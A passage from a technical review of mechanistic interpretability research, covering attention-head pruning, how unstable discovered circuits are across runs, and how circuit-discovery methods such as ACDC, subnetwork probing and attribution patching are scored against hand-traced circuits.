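| QQP | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| SST-2 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| QNLI | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| CoLA | 0.13 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| STS-B | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Before retraining, the super-survivors were no better than guessing on MNLI and QQP, and barely better on SST-2 and QNLI. So they are not a compact circuit that fine-tuned BERT uses for these tasks, even though they were the most consistently "important" components.

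Prasanna and colleagues stress that random and bad subnetworks did nearly as well as super-survivors on six of the nine tasks. On three of those six, MRPC, RTE and WNLI, the similarity means little because none of the small subnetworks did more than 3 points better than always giving the most common label. After retraining, the choice of components made almost no difference on MNLI, QQP and SST-2 but a large difference on QNLI, CoLA and STS-B. The super-survivors must have had some advantage on those last three tasks, although Prasanna and colleagues found no sign that linguistically meaningful attention patterns were more common in them.

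### Repeated fits on one fixed model

Different seeds can also lead to different heads when the model itself stays the same. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, put a gate between 0 and 1 on every head of a language model, froze the weights, and trained only the gates to make the correct text more probable. A gate may end up near 1 because the head helps, or just because nothing pushed it down. They therefore fitted the gates twice from a shared starting point, with opposite penalties:

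L(G) = −Σ log P(y | x; G) − λ Σ σ⁻¹(G)

Here G is the set of gates, y is the correct text after the prompt x, and σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the sigmoid, clipped to keep it finite. A positive λ pushes gates towards 1 and gives the fit G⁺. A negative λ pushes them towards 0 and gives G⁻. The push is weak, so it should move only the gates of heads that hardly affect the task.

| Role of the head | Gate in G⁺ | Gate in G⁻ | Score |
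|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | near 1 | near 1 | G⁻ |
| Interfering | near 0 | near 0 | 1 − G⁺ |
| Irrelevant | near 1 | near 0 | G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |

Nam and colleagues fitted the gates with ten seeds for each of four Llama 3 models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on three kinds of task. Switching heads off had the effects expected from their roles. But the roles varied a lot, and overall 84.0% of heads scored at least 0.5 for facilitating or interfering in at least one run. The table shows the range across the four models for facilitating heads.

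| Task | Facilitating in all ten runs | Facilitating in at least one run |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

These percentages depend on the number of runs, so they should be compared with chance. On syntax, about a quarter of the heads had a facilitating score of at least 0.5. If each run had picked a quarter of the heads at random, about 95% would have been picked at least once in ten runs, and almost none would have been picked every time. The actual runs agreed somewhat more than that. The results for mathematics were much more stable. About half the heads were facilitating, and random picks would have selected only 0.2% of heads in all ten runs.

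Some heads switched roles between runs. On syntax, the share of heads that facilitated in at least one run and the share that interfered in at least one run add up to between 119% and 129%, depending on the model, so at least 19% of the heads in each model must have had both labels. Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active, and that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that are each sufficient for a task.

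That fits the OR gate described earlier, where learned gates keep only one of the two heads. A run with another seed may keep the other, so repeated runs can find both heads where a single run misses one. Differences between models cannot explain the result, because the weights never changed. Near-ties could still explain part of it, since the gate of a head with almost no effect may settle on either side of 0.5. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds which heads matter without showing what those heads compute.

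*K-MSHC* (Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty, 2025) made redundancy part of the definition of a circuit. A *minimum sufficient head circuit* is the smallest set of heads such that the model does badly without the set, and putting back any K of its heads restores a chosen share of the lost performance. In the OR gate with K = 1, the set contains both x and y, because putting back either one restores the output.

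They searched for such sets in Gemma-9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, 20 times for each of three tasks. The heads they found varied between searches, which they take as a hint that several equivalent circuits exist. Some "super-heads" still turned up in almost every search on grammar and on checking sums, but none did on word problems.

The evidence for equivalent circuits is weak because the search was noisy and the standard was low. The search tested only ten random subsets of heads at each step, on small batches of examples. The score measured how well a simple classifier could separate correct from incorrect examples using the model's final vectors, rather than using the model's own answers. For sums, this score was 0.99 in the full model and 0.55 without the critical layers, and ten heads counted as sufficient if they raised it to 0.66.

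### Whether a task has one circuit

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately searched for alternative circuits. They learned masks on the edges of GPT-2 for the indirect-object task, then repeated the search with an added penalty for reusing edges from the first result. The two resulting subgraphs had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The two subgraphs shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46.

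Adding more runs further shrank the set of edges they shared. Across 20 runs that differed only in their random starting point, just 20 edges appeared in every run, or 11 with the penalty. Average accuracy stayed above 99% in both cases. ACDC also gave different circuits when Chen, Jin and colleagues changed the order in which it tested the heads in a layer. Its circuits had 353 edges on average, of which 174 appeared in every run.

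The circuits differ more when they have less to reproduce, because more circuits can pass a lenient test. With Edge Pruning, which also learns masks on edges, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 34% when the search had to match GPT-2's probabilities for all tokens, and by 6.4% when it only had to get the right name.

Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that these alternatives are unlike backup heads because all of them are active while the model runs normally. Their own figures make this doubtful. When they removed the first subgraph and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46.2%, about chance. Yet what remained included 1,193 of the 1,289 edges in the second subgraph, which was always right on its own. Either the 96 edges shared by the two subgraphs are essential, or the remaining edges outside the second subgraph interfere with it. In an OR gate, by contrast, removing one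 input leaves the other working.

On their own, the 11 edges common to all the penalised runs gave the right answer more than 90% of the time, and just three edges gave it 86.7% of the time. These three lead from the input through the first MLP to the value input of a single head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the score of any name it attends to. With its queries and keys cut off, the head presumably attends equally to every token, so it lowers the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once. "Mary" ends up with the higher score, but not by the route that Wang and colleagues traced in the intact model. If this explanation is right, a subgraph can pass a test of sufficiency using a computation that the model does not normally rely on.

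Different edges can also carry the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a sequence of tokens. They varied how common the tokens were and repeated each search three times. The circuits differed, even between repeated searches under the same conditions. But edges that appeared only in circuits for rare tokens, for example, also helped with common ones. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

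Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that a search algorithm picks one of many interchangeable descriptions of the same mechanism. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two. The conclusion applies only to connections between whole components, since the mechanisms might still differ at particular token positions or inside a head.

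### Telling the causes apart

Results can be unstable even when the scores are accurate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that the importance of components in GPT-2 small varies from input to input even when it is computed exactly. A circuit search averages these values over a limited dataset and then applies a cut-off, so small differences in the averages can produce different circuits. Still, a better score can help. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), a new edge score gave circuits that were at least as stable on resampled data as those from an established gradient method, and about as faithful.

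What a disagreement between runs can reveal depends on what the researchers changed and what they kept fixed.

| Study | What changed between runs | What disagreement may reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Prasanna and colleagues | The fine-tuned model, and with it the scores | Different models or near-ties |
| Budhraja and colleagues | A random choice of heads, followed by retraining | How well each choice can be trained |
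| Nam and colleagues | The seed for fitting the gates | Near-ties or several sufficient sets |
| Chowdhary and colleagues | Random choices during the search | A noisy search, near-ties or several sufficient sets |
| Chen, Jin and colleagues | The starting masks and the penalty for reusing edges | Several subgraphs that are sufficient when the rest is off |

Testing every combination avoids the uncertainty of a search, if there are few enough components. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this with groups of 12 neurons from the MLPs of three small language models. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from a question about the first step alone, which often changed the answer from "Paris" to "France", and then tried all 4,096 subsets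 of the 12.

Often, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the model's preference to the other answer. Among the questions where the whole group could do this, such subsets existed for 3 of 10 in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B. Retraining and near-ties in a ranking cannot explain this, because the weights were fixed and Yavuz measured every subset directly. But having several ways to change an answer does not mean a model has several ways to produce it. Separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions on which the models were less confident, but only 4 of the 13 on which they were more confident. This pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results, but it suggests that some of the apparent redundancy comes from answers that are easy to overturn.

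## What the surviving heads attend to

Two groups examined what the heads that survive pruning attend to, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Voita and colleagues found that the surviving heads of a translation model have recognisable roles, such as linking a verb to its object. Prasanna and colleagues found almost no connection in BERT between whether a head survived and whether its attention pattern could be linguistic.

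### Three roles in a translation encoder

Voita and colleagues first scored the encoder's heads with layer-wise relevance propagation, which estimates how much each head contributed to the score of the model's preferred next word. In each layer, a few heads scored far above the rest. The researchers looked mainly at these heads' attention, noticed three kinds of behaviour, and wrote a criterion for each.

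A head is *positional* if its largest attention weight goes to the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, this was always the previous or next token. A *syntactic* head gives its largest weight to a word that has a particular grammatical relation to the current one, according to an automatic parser. Because many related words are usually a fixed distance apart, a head could score well using position alone. A syntactic head therefore has to be at least 10% more accurate than a rule that always picks the most common relative position. The third role, attending to *rare words*, was found in a single head in the first layer.

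The table gives the accuracy of the best head and of the position rule, in percent, for the two English-to-Russian models.

| Relation | WMT: best head | WMT: position rule | OpenSubtitles: best head | OpenSubtitles: position rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb to its subject | 45 | 35 | 77 | 45 |
| Subject to its verb | 52 | 35 | 70 | 45 |
| Verb to its object | 78 | 41 | 61 | 46 |
| Object to its verb | 73 | 41 | 84 | 46 |
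| Noun to its adjective | 74 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Adjective to its noun | 82 | 72 | 81 | 80 |
| Verb to its adverb | 48 | 46 | 38 | 33 |
| Adverb to its verb | 52 | 46 | 42 | 33 |

The evidence is good for subjects and objects but weak for the other relations. If the threshold means 10 percentage points, no head in the OpenSubtitles model meets it for adjectives or adverbs. Even a head that meets it may often attend to something else. The best head for finding a verb's subject on WMT was wrong more than half the time.

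In OpenSubtitles sentences whose rarest token was not among the 500 most common, the rare-word head attended most to the rarest token 66% of the time, and to one of the two rarest 83% of the time.

After learned gates cut the OpenSubtitles encoder from 48 heads to 17, every role still had at least one head. Voita and colleagues concluded that specialised heads are the last to be pruned, but they did not compare this result with chance. If 17 of 48 heads survived at random, a role with one head would survive 35% of the time, and a role with three heads would keep at least one 74% of the time. Random pruning would therefore seldom preserve every role, so the result is probably not luck, but some of the roles could easily have survived by chance.

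The result is also limited to the encoder. When Voita and colleagues put gates on all three kinds of attention, training removed encoder heads first. Li and colleagues saw the same in a smaller German-to-English model, where no encoder heads remained once the total fell below 16. That model could still translate with only four heads, but its BLEU score fell by 4.22 points. So the heads with readable roles outlast other encoder heads, but the translation model depends more on the other two kinds of attention.

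### Five patterns in BERT

An attention map is a grid of attention weights, with a row for each token and a column for each token it can attend to. Prasanna and colleagues sorted these maps by appearance into five classes that Kovaleva and colleagues had defined in 2019.

| Class | Where the head attends |
|---|---|
| Diagonal | The previous or next word |
| Vertical | Punctuation and special tokens |
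| Vertical and diagonal | Both of these |
| Block | Evenly across a sentence |
| Heterogeneous | Anything else |

Prasanna and colleagues counted only heterogeneous attention maps as possibly linguistic. A heterogeneous map need not follow any grammatical relation, so the share of such maps is an upper limit on the share that are linguistic. They classified the maps with a small image-recognition network trained on 400 hand-labelled examples, which had an F1 score of 0.81.

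Attention weights can misrepresent how much each token contributes, because a head multiplies them by vectors of different lengths. For example, a weight of 0.9 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2. Prasanna and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each weight multiplied by the length of its vector. They labelled 600 more maps for this version, and the classifier had an F1 score of 0.74.

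Whether a head survived pruning in all five fine-tuning runs was almost uncorrelated with whether it had heterogeneous maps, with a correlation of 0.015 for the raw weights and 0.025 for the adjusted ones. Compared with all 144 heads, the survivors had considerably more block and vertical patterns in their raw maps. On three tasks, the vertical pattern was still common among them after the adjustment.

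### Why the two results differ

The studies differ in at least four ways, any of which might explain the clash.

| | Voita and colleagues | Prasanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Translation | Classifying and comparing sentences |
| How heads survive | Learned gates | Gradient scores, in all five runs |
| Weights during pruning | Encoder weights keep changing | Fixed |
| What counts as a role | Neighbouring words, four grammatical relations, rare words | Any pattern outside four simple classes |

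The studies' definitions explain part of the difference between their findings. A positional head counts as having a role in the first study, but in the second its attention map is classified as diagonal and therefore not linguistic. Prasanna and colleagues report that many important heads in BERT have diagonal patterns. The rare-word head's map would probably be classified as vertical, because most tokens attend to the same word. Only the syntactic heads would clearly belong in the heterogeneous class.

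The heterogeneous class is also so broad that it could hide a strong effect. Suppose 72 of BERT's 144 heads are heterogeneous, only six of these are syntactic, and all six are among 24 survivors. If the other 18 survivors are chosen at random from the remaining heads, the correlation between surviving and being heterogeneous is only about 0.10, even though every syntactic head survived. The measured correlations are even lower, but errors by the map classifier would reduce them further.

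Voita and colleagues found their head roles by looking mainly at heads that already seemed important, which makes a link between roles and importance more likely. The five classes of BERT attention maps, however, did not depend on importance.

Further training during pruning may also affect whether important heads are interpretable. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* discusses a similar conflict between the translation results and Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that the head whose removal hurts BERT most in each layer is usually not interpretable. The paper conjectures that important heads tend to be interpretable if the other heads can adapt during pruning, but not if the others stay fixed. The translation experiments fit this conjecture, since some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as pruning went on. Voita and colleagues also determined the roles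 of the 17 surviving heads after pruning, so a head may have survived first and acquired its role later.

Training after pruning is probably not enough by itself. Budhraja and colleagues also trained their pruned models further, and still found that a head's role was little help in deciding what to prune. But they themselves chose which heads to remove, whereas learned gates select heads while the weights adapt. Timing also matters. In *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020), removing up to three quarters of a translation model's heads early in training lowered BLEU by only 0.1 on average, but removing them before training gave worse translations.

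Li and colleagues came closest to separating the other explanations, because they tested gradient scores and learned gates on both BERT and a translation model. The choice of method made a large difference in both models. With 24 heads left and the weights frozen, the translation model scored about 0 BLEU when the heads were selected by gradient score and more than 20 when the selection was learned. So the two methods can keep very different heads even when the task and the weights are the same. But Li and colleagues did not examine what the heads attended to, so their results don't show which method favours interpretable heads.

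The different definitions therefore contribute to the conflict, but the existing experiments cannot separate the effects of task, selection method and further training. Researchers could separate these effects by applying both sets of labels to every head, before and after pruning, in models like those of Li and colleagues.

### Theories of why heads can go

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, study a model simple enough for them to derive how its heads develop during training. Each input is a list of token vectors, of which one contains a signal and the rest are pure noise. The signal is a mixture of F hidden features, which are fixed directions, and the proportions vary from input to input. The model has to output the token with the signal:

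output = (1/H) Σₕ softmax(X kₕ)ᵀ X

Here X is the matrix of stacked tokens, H is the number of heads, and kₕ is the vector that head h learns. The head attends most to tokens that point in the direction of kₕ. During training, all the heads first move together towards the average signal. They later separate, learning the strongest features first.

Sagitova and colleagues then trained models with eight heads (H) and four features (F), and removed heads one at a time. They could remove about H − F heads, here four, without much loss, which leaves roughly one head per feature. This is a numerical result from five training runs, not a theorem. Each model has a single layer and no output matrix, residual connection or MLP. Its queries do not depend on the input, and all its heads count equally.

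The formula cannot yet predict how many heads BERT can lose, because nobody has an independent count of the features that a task like MNLI requires. Inferring that count, F, from the number of removable heads would make the formula true by definition. Even with as many heads as features, heads using the ordinary softmax learned mixtures of features instead of one feature each.

Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, asks how many relations between tokens the queries and keys of one layer can store. The resource is the total key dimension, D = h × dₖ, where h is the number of heads and dₖ is the length of each head's keys. Suppose that there are m possible tokens, that each has one other token to attend to, and that token vectors have d entries. When m is much larger than d, the vectors overlap, and a head that stores many relations gets interference from all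 of them. Spreading the relations over several heads reduces the interference:

- With m/d heads, Adler's construction needs D to grow as (m/d) log m.
- With one head, it needs D to grow as (m/d)² log m.

For m = 512 tokens and vectors of d = 64 numbers, m/d is 8, so one head would need about eight times the total key dimension, ignoring constants. A different single-head design might need less. In small trained models, the smallest D that worked was close to 1.19 × (m log m)/d.

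Adler suggests that heads are prunable when a model has more capacity than it needs, and that storing important relations in several heads may reduce noise. This would explain why spare heads exist, but it doesn't predict how many there are or which. The theory covers only where heads attend in a single layer, not what information they then move. However, Adler found the same advantage for multiple heads in a complete one-layer transformer with GPT-2's token vectors.

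Both theories make it doubtful that a single label can describe a head. A head that mixes features or stores many relations may seem to track syntax on one set of sentences and do something else on another.

### Why a map does not establish a function

At token i, a head adds the following to the residual stream:

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ W

An attention map shows only the attention weights αᵢⱼ. The values vⱼ and the head's block W of the output matrix determine what information the head moves, and later layers determine whether that information has any effect.

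*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* proves that a two-layer transformer can continue strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", with attention spread evenly over all the tokens so far. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to identify the last unmatched opening bracket. The values of an opening bracket and its partner cancel out, which leaves only the unmatched brackets in the sum, and an MLP works out which of them came last. The attention map would be blank even though the model needs the attention layer to solve the task. Trained models also usually lacked the pattern we might expect, in which a head attends to the last unmatched bracket, despite accuracies of at least 97%.

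A clear attention pattern can also mislead. In the same paper, a four-layer transformer learned to copy strings of brackets with over 96% accuracy, yet some of its attention was clearly on closing brackets, which doesn't help with copying. The residual connections can carry each token to the output without any attention.

Similar attention patterns can even accompany opposite pruning results. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) describes heads in recent language models that attend mostly to the token marking the start of the text. The paper treats these heads as dumping grounds for unneeded attention and uses the pattern to choose which heads to prune. In BERT, by contrast, vertical patterns, which include attention to special tokens, were more common among the heads that survived pruning.

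*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) supplements attention maps with each head's direct effect on the output scores. On the indirect-object task, it uses the label "S-Inhibitor" for heads that attend to the repeated name and lower its score. This is better than using attention maps alone, but it can still confuse two mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, the Negative Name Movers lower a name's score directly, while the S-Inhibition Heads act through the queries of other heads.

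### The missing interventions

Neither study establishes a mechanistic claim. Voita and colleagues proposed roles for particular heads but tested them only by pruning a model whose weights were still changing. They also suspected that the OpenSubtitles model tracks subjects better than the WMT model because 53% of subjects in the OpenSubtitles data are in the first or second person, compared with about 9% in WMT. Russian verbs often change with the person of the subject, so the model would need this information to choose the right form.

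To test this, one could freeze the trained model, remove the subject-tracking heads, and count errors in verb endings. As a control, one could remove the same number of unlabelled heads from the same layers. One could then force a subject-tracking head to attend to a different noun or pronoun, changing nothing else in the model. If the head supplies the subject's grammatical person, the Russian verb should change to match the new word. Path patching could show which later heads or MLPs use this information. Replacing a positional head's attention with a fixed link to the neighbouring token would show whether only position matters.

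Prasanna and colleagues made a narrower claim and did not assign a function to any head. Their correlations are evidence against one simple explanation of why heads survive, but the researchers acknowledge that combinations of heads could still encode linguistic information. One could test this by swapping the outputs of groups of surviving heads between two sentences that differ in a single grammatical feature, then checking whether BERT's answer changes accordingly.

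## Head scores tested against known circuits

By 2023, researchers had traced a few circuits by hand. This made it possible to test a pruning score by running it on a model with a known circuit and checking whether the circuit's components ranked highest. Conmy and colleagues tested two pruning methods this way, the head importance score and subnetwork probing, and compared both with their own search algorithm, ACDC.

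### How ACDC searches

ACDC automates one part of the work that Wang and colleagues did by hand. The researcher still chooses the task, the sentences, a contrasting input for each sentence, and how finely to divide the model into nodes. The algorithm then decides which edges to remove:

1. Start with the whole graph G as the candidate circuit H, and order its nodes from the output back to the input.
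2. Take the first node and one of the edges that enter it. Replace the signal on that edge with the signal from the contrasting input.
3. Run the model and measure the KL divergence of its output from the intact model's output. If removing the edge raised the divergence by less than a threshold τ, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Do the same for the node's other incoming edges, then move on to the next node.

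In symbols, ACDC removes an edge if

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

A higher τ gives a smaller circuit. Each removal is judged against the current circuit, not the full model, so small losses can add up. With τ = 0.0575, for example, eight removals that each raise the divergence by 0.05 would all pass and together raise it by 0.40.

At that threshold, ACDC kept nine attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. The search took eight minutes on one processor because Conmy and colleagues did not split the heads into queries, keys and values. When they split the heads and used a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included Negative Name Movers, which the first had missed, but also several heads that Wang and colleagues had not found.

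### Turning pruning methods into circuit finders

Conmy and colleagues had to change subnetwork probing (SP), the method of Cao and colleagues, in three ways. They dropped the output layer that converts BERT's vectors into labels, and they trained the masks to reproduce the intact model's outputs instead of the correct answers. They also put the masks on the outputs of components rather than on weights, so that a mask of 0 could replace a component's output with its output on the contrasting input.

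They changed the head importance score in similar ways and called the result HISP (Head Importance Score for Pruning):

- A task metric F, such as the logit difference, takes the place of the loss.
- Turning down a mask moves a component's output towards its output on the contrasting input, not towards zero.
- The scores cover the query, key and value of each head and the output of each MLP, not just whole heads.

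The second change alters the formula. Let C(x) be a component's output on the original input and C(x′) its output on the contrasting one. With mask ξ, the component passes on

ξ C(x) + (1 − ξ) C(x′)

The derivative of this with respect to ξ is C(x) − C(x′). By the chain rule, the score averaged over n examples is therefore

I = (1/n) Σᵢ |(C(xᵢ) − C(xᵢ′))ᵀ ∂F(xᵢ)/∂C(xᵢ)|

If C(x′) is zero and F is the loss, this is the same score that Michel and colleagues used. Suppose a component outputs (2, 1) on the original input and (2, −1) on the contrasting one, and the gradient is (0.5, 0.3). Setting C(x′) to zero gives 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. Using the component's output on the contrasting input gives 0 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because the first number is the same on both inputs and its difference is zero.

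### The same formula from activation patching

We can reach this formula without thinking about pruning at all. Activation patching replaces C(x) with C(x′) and measures how F changes. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the change without running the patched model:

F(patched) − F(x) ≈ (C(x′) − C(x))ᵀ ∂F(x)/∂C(x)

This is attribution patching, which Nanda introduced in *Attribution Patching* as a fast approximation to activation patching. For a single example, it is the HISP score with the opposite sign and no absolute value. Conmy and colleagues state in their appendix that the two are equivalent "up to the absolute value sign".

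Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, then applied the estimate to edges. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

s(u → v) = (u(x′) − u(x))ᵀ ∂F/∂(input of v)

The input of v is a sum with one term per incoming edge, so changing any term changes the sum by the same amount. The gradient at v's input therefore applies to all of v's incoming edges. Scoring every edge in the model takes only one forward pass on each input and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP) then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores.

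A head's score can also hide large edge scores that cancel out. The head's output is added to several later inputs, so on a single example, its signed score is the sum of the scores of its outgoing edges. If a head has two outgoing edges that score +0.5 and −0.5, it scores 0 and ranks last among heads by magnitude, while both edges could rank near the top among edges.

Conmy and colleagues took HISP from Michel and colleagues' work on head pruning and listed their changes. Syed and colleagues instead trace EAP to Nanda's attribution patching, and mention the head importance score only as one of several existing methods. Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic as a shortcut for activation patching, whereas Michel and colleagues related their score to earlier work on pruning image networks. Nanda probably arrived at the same formula independently, because anyone who estimates the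 effect of a replacement from a single gradient will end up with it.

### The recovery test

Conmy and colleagues used five tasks with a published circuit or a known program behind them.

| Task | Model | What the model must do | Edges in the reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Complete a sentence with the right name | 1,041 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | Complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year | 262 |
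| Docstring | Four attention layers, no MLPs | Name the next argument in a Python function's documentation | 37 |
| Proportion | Weights compiled from a program | Give the fraction of characters so far that are "x" | 10 |
| Reverse | Weights compiled from a program | Reverse a list | 15 |

Each method has a setting that controls the size of its circuit: τ for ACDC, the penalty λ for SP, and the number of components kept for HISP. For each value of this setting, Conmy and colleagues calculated the share of reference edges that the method found and the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Plotting the first against the second gives an ROC curve. The area under this curve is 1 for perfect recovery and about 0.5 for random choices. Conmy and colleagues joined the points pessimistically, which helps explain why some areas are far below 0.5.

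The table gives the areas for the three language tasks. "Objective" is the quantity that each method used to choose edges or components.

| Ablation | Objective | Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | KL divergence | Indirect object | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Counterfactual | KL divergence | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual | KL divergence | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
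| Counterfactual | Task metric | Indirect object | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Counterfactual | Task metric | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| Counterfactual | Task metric | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| Zero | KL divergence | Indirect object | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zero | KL divergence | Greater-Than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| Zero | KL divergence | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
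| Zero | Task metric | Indirect object | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |
| Zero | Task metric | Greater-Than | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| Zero | Task metric | Docstring | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |

ACDC recovered the circuits in both compiled models perfectly with zero ablation. With counterfactual ablation, it scored 0.679 on the proportion task, the same as HISP, and 0.200 on the reversal task, where HISP scored 0.577.

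Bhaskar and colleagues later left these pruning methods out of their experiments because, they wrote, Conmy and colleagues had found them "to perform much worse than ACDC". The table does not support so strong a statement. ACDC scored highest on all three tasks with counterfactual ablation and KL divergence, the combination that Conmy and colleagues recommend, but SP was within 0.05 of it each time. HISP's average score over the three language tasks was higher than ACDC's in the other three combinations of ablation and objective, for example 0.788 to 0.674 with counterfactual ablation and the task metric. Conmy and colleagues themselves described ACDC as competitive with the gradient-based methods and not robust.

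In their course notes *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) also read the results as relatively poor for ACDC, giving it an average of 0.596 against 0.692 for SP. Those averages do not match the paper's current tables. Atkinson argues that the lasting contribution was the idea that researchers can automate the search for circuits and grade the algorithms against known circuits.

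### Two oddities in the HISP results

The HISP figures also call for caution. Syed and colleagues point out that attribution patching cannot work with KL divergence, because the divergence has zero gradient when nothing has been ablated. If P is the intact model's probabilities and Q the altered model's, a small change dQ changes the divergence by −Σ P(y) dQ(y)/Q(y). Before any ablation, Q equals P, so this is −Σ dQ(y), which is zero because probabilities always sum to one. Taking absolute values, which fixed the original score, does not help here because the gradient is zero on every example.

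By this argument, HISP should give every component a score of zero under KL divergence, yet HISP itself scored well above 0.5 on all three tasks, which the published formula does not explain. The type of ablation also made almost no difference to HISP's results. Across the five tasks and two objectives, seven of the eight comparable pairs of results are identical to three decimal places, even though the formula subtracts C(x′) for only one type of ablation. Perhaps the code did not follow the formula in every run. The results with counterfactual ablation and the task metric best match the method as described.

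### Counting edges for methods that choose nodes

HISP and SP choose components, while the reference circuits are lists of edges. To compare them, Conmy and colleagues counted every edge between two kept components as part of the circuit. This can penalise a method that has chosen all the right components. Suppose a circuit is a chain of ten components in ten different layers, each feeding only the next, so that it has nine edges. A method that picks exactly these ten components would be counted as choosing all 45 possible edges between them, 36 of which are errors.

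Conmy and colleagues therefore also graded the methods on nodes alone. This did not favour HISP on the indirect-object task, though one might expect it to. With counterfactual ablation and the task metric, HISP fell from 0.836 to 0.728, while ACDC rose from 0.589 to 0.777 and SP from 0.707 to 0.797. HISP therefore leads in that setting only when the methods are graded on edges.

The reason may be how they built the reference circuit. Wang and colleagues had described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues linked every head in one class to every head in the next, and added all the connections between these heads and the MLPs. A method that includes every edge between its chosen components will match such a dense reference fairly well.

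With counterfactual ablation and KL divergence, the node-level scores averaged 0.907 for ACDC, 0.866 for SP and 0.730 for HISP across the three language tasks. "Much worse" fairly describes HISP here, though this is one of the KL results that are hard to interpret. With the task metric, the averages were 0.827 for ACDC, 0.850 for SP and 0.749 for HISP.

### Networks with scrambled weights

A good method should also find no circuit in a network that doesn't have one. To test this, Conmy and colleagues shuffled parts of each layer's query, key and value matrices and the biases of the MLPs. This destroys what the model has learned but leaves the typical size of its activations much the same. They then searched the scrambled network for a subgraph with outputs close to those of the trained network, where any success would be spurious. Cao and colleagues had used random versions of BERT for the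 same purpose.

The main test was induction, in which a model that has seen "Vernon Dursley" earlier in a text has to continue "Petunia Durs" with "ley". The model had two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. All the methods came much closer to the trained network's outputs when they searched that network than when they searched a scrambled version of it, so all of them were detecting real structure. But with zero ablation, HISP and SP also found subgraphs of the scrambled network that reduced the divergence from the trained network's outputs, and SP did so to some extent with counterfactual ablation.

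For SP, this is the familiar problem that choosing a mask is a kind of training. HISP trains nothing, so its improvement was probably a side effect of zeroing scrambled heads that had been making the output worse. Conmy and colleagues did not report the problem for HISP with counterfactual ablation, the version closest to attribution patching.

### How good are the reference circuits?

A recovery score is only as reliable as the circuit it treats as correct. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that hand-traced circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Their version of the indirect-object circuit had a logit difference of 3.24, compared with 4.11 for the full model on the same sentences.

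The docstring task is a more serious case. The researchers who first studied its circuit had suggested which edges matter but had no software to test them, and Conmy and colleagues later ran the test.

| Docstring circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the model | Mean logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, τ = 0.095 | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
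| ACDC, τ = 0.005 | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |

A negative logit difference means the circuit favours a wrong argument over the right one. The reference circuit therefore fails at the task it is supposed to explain, at least when counterfactual activations replace everything outside it. ACDC's 34-edge circuit closely resembles the reference and fails in the same way, while the 258-edge circuit's behaviour is much closer to the model's. ACDC's recovery scores were higher on this task than on the other two language tasks, but they partly measure agreement with a circuit that does not work by itself.

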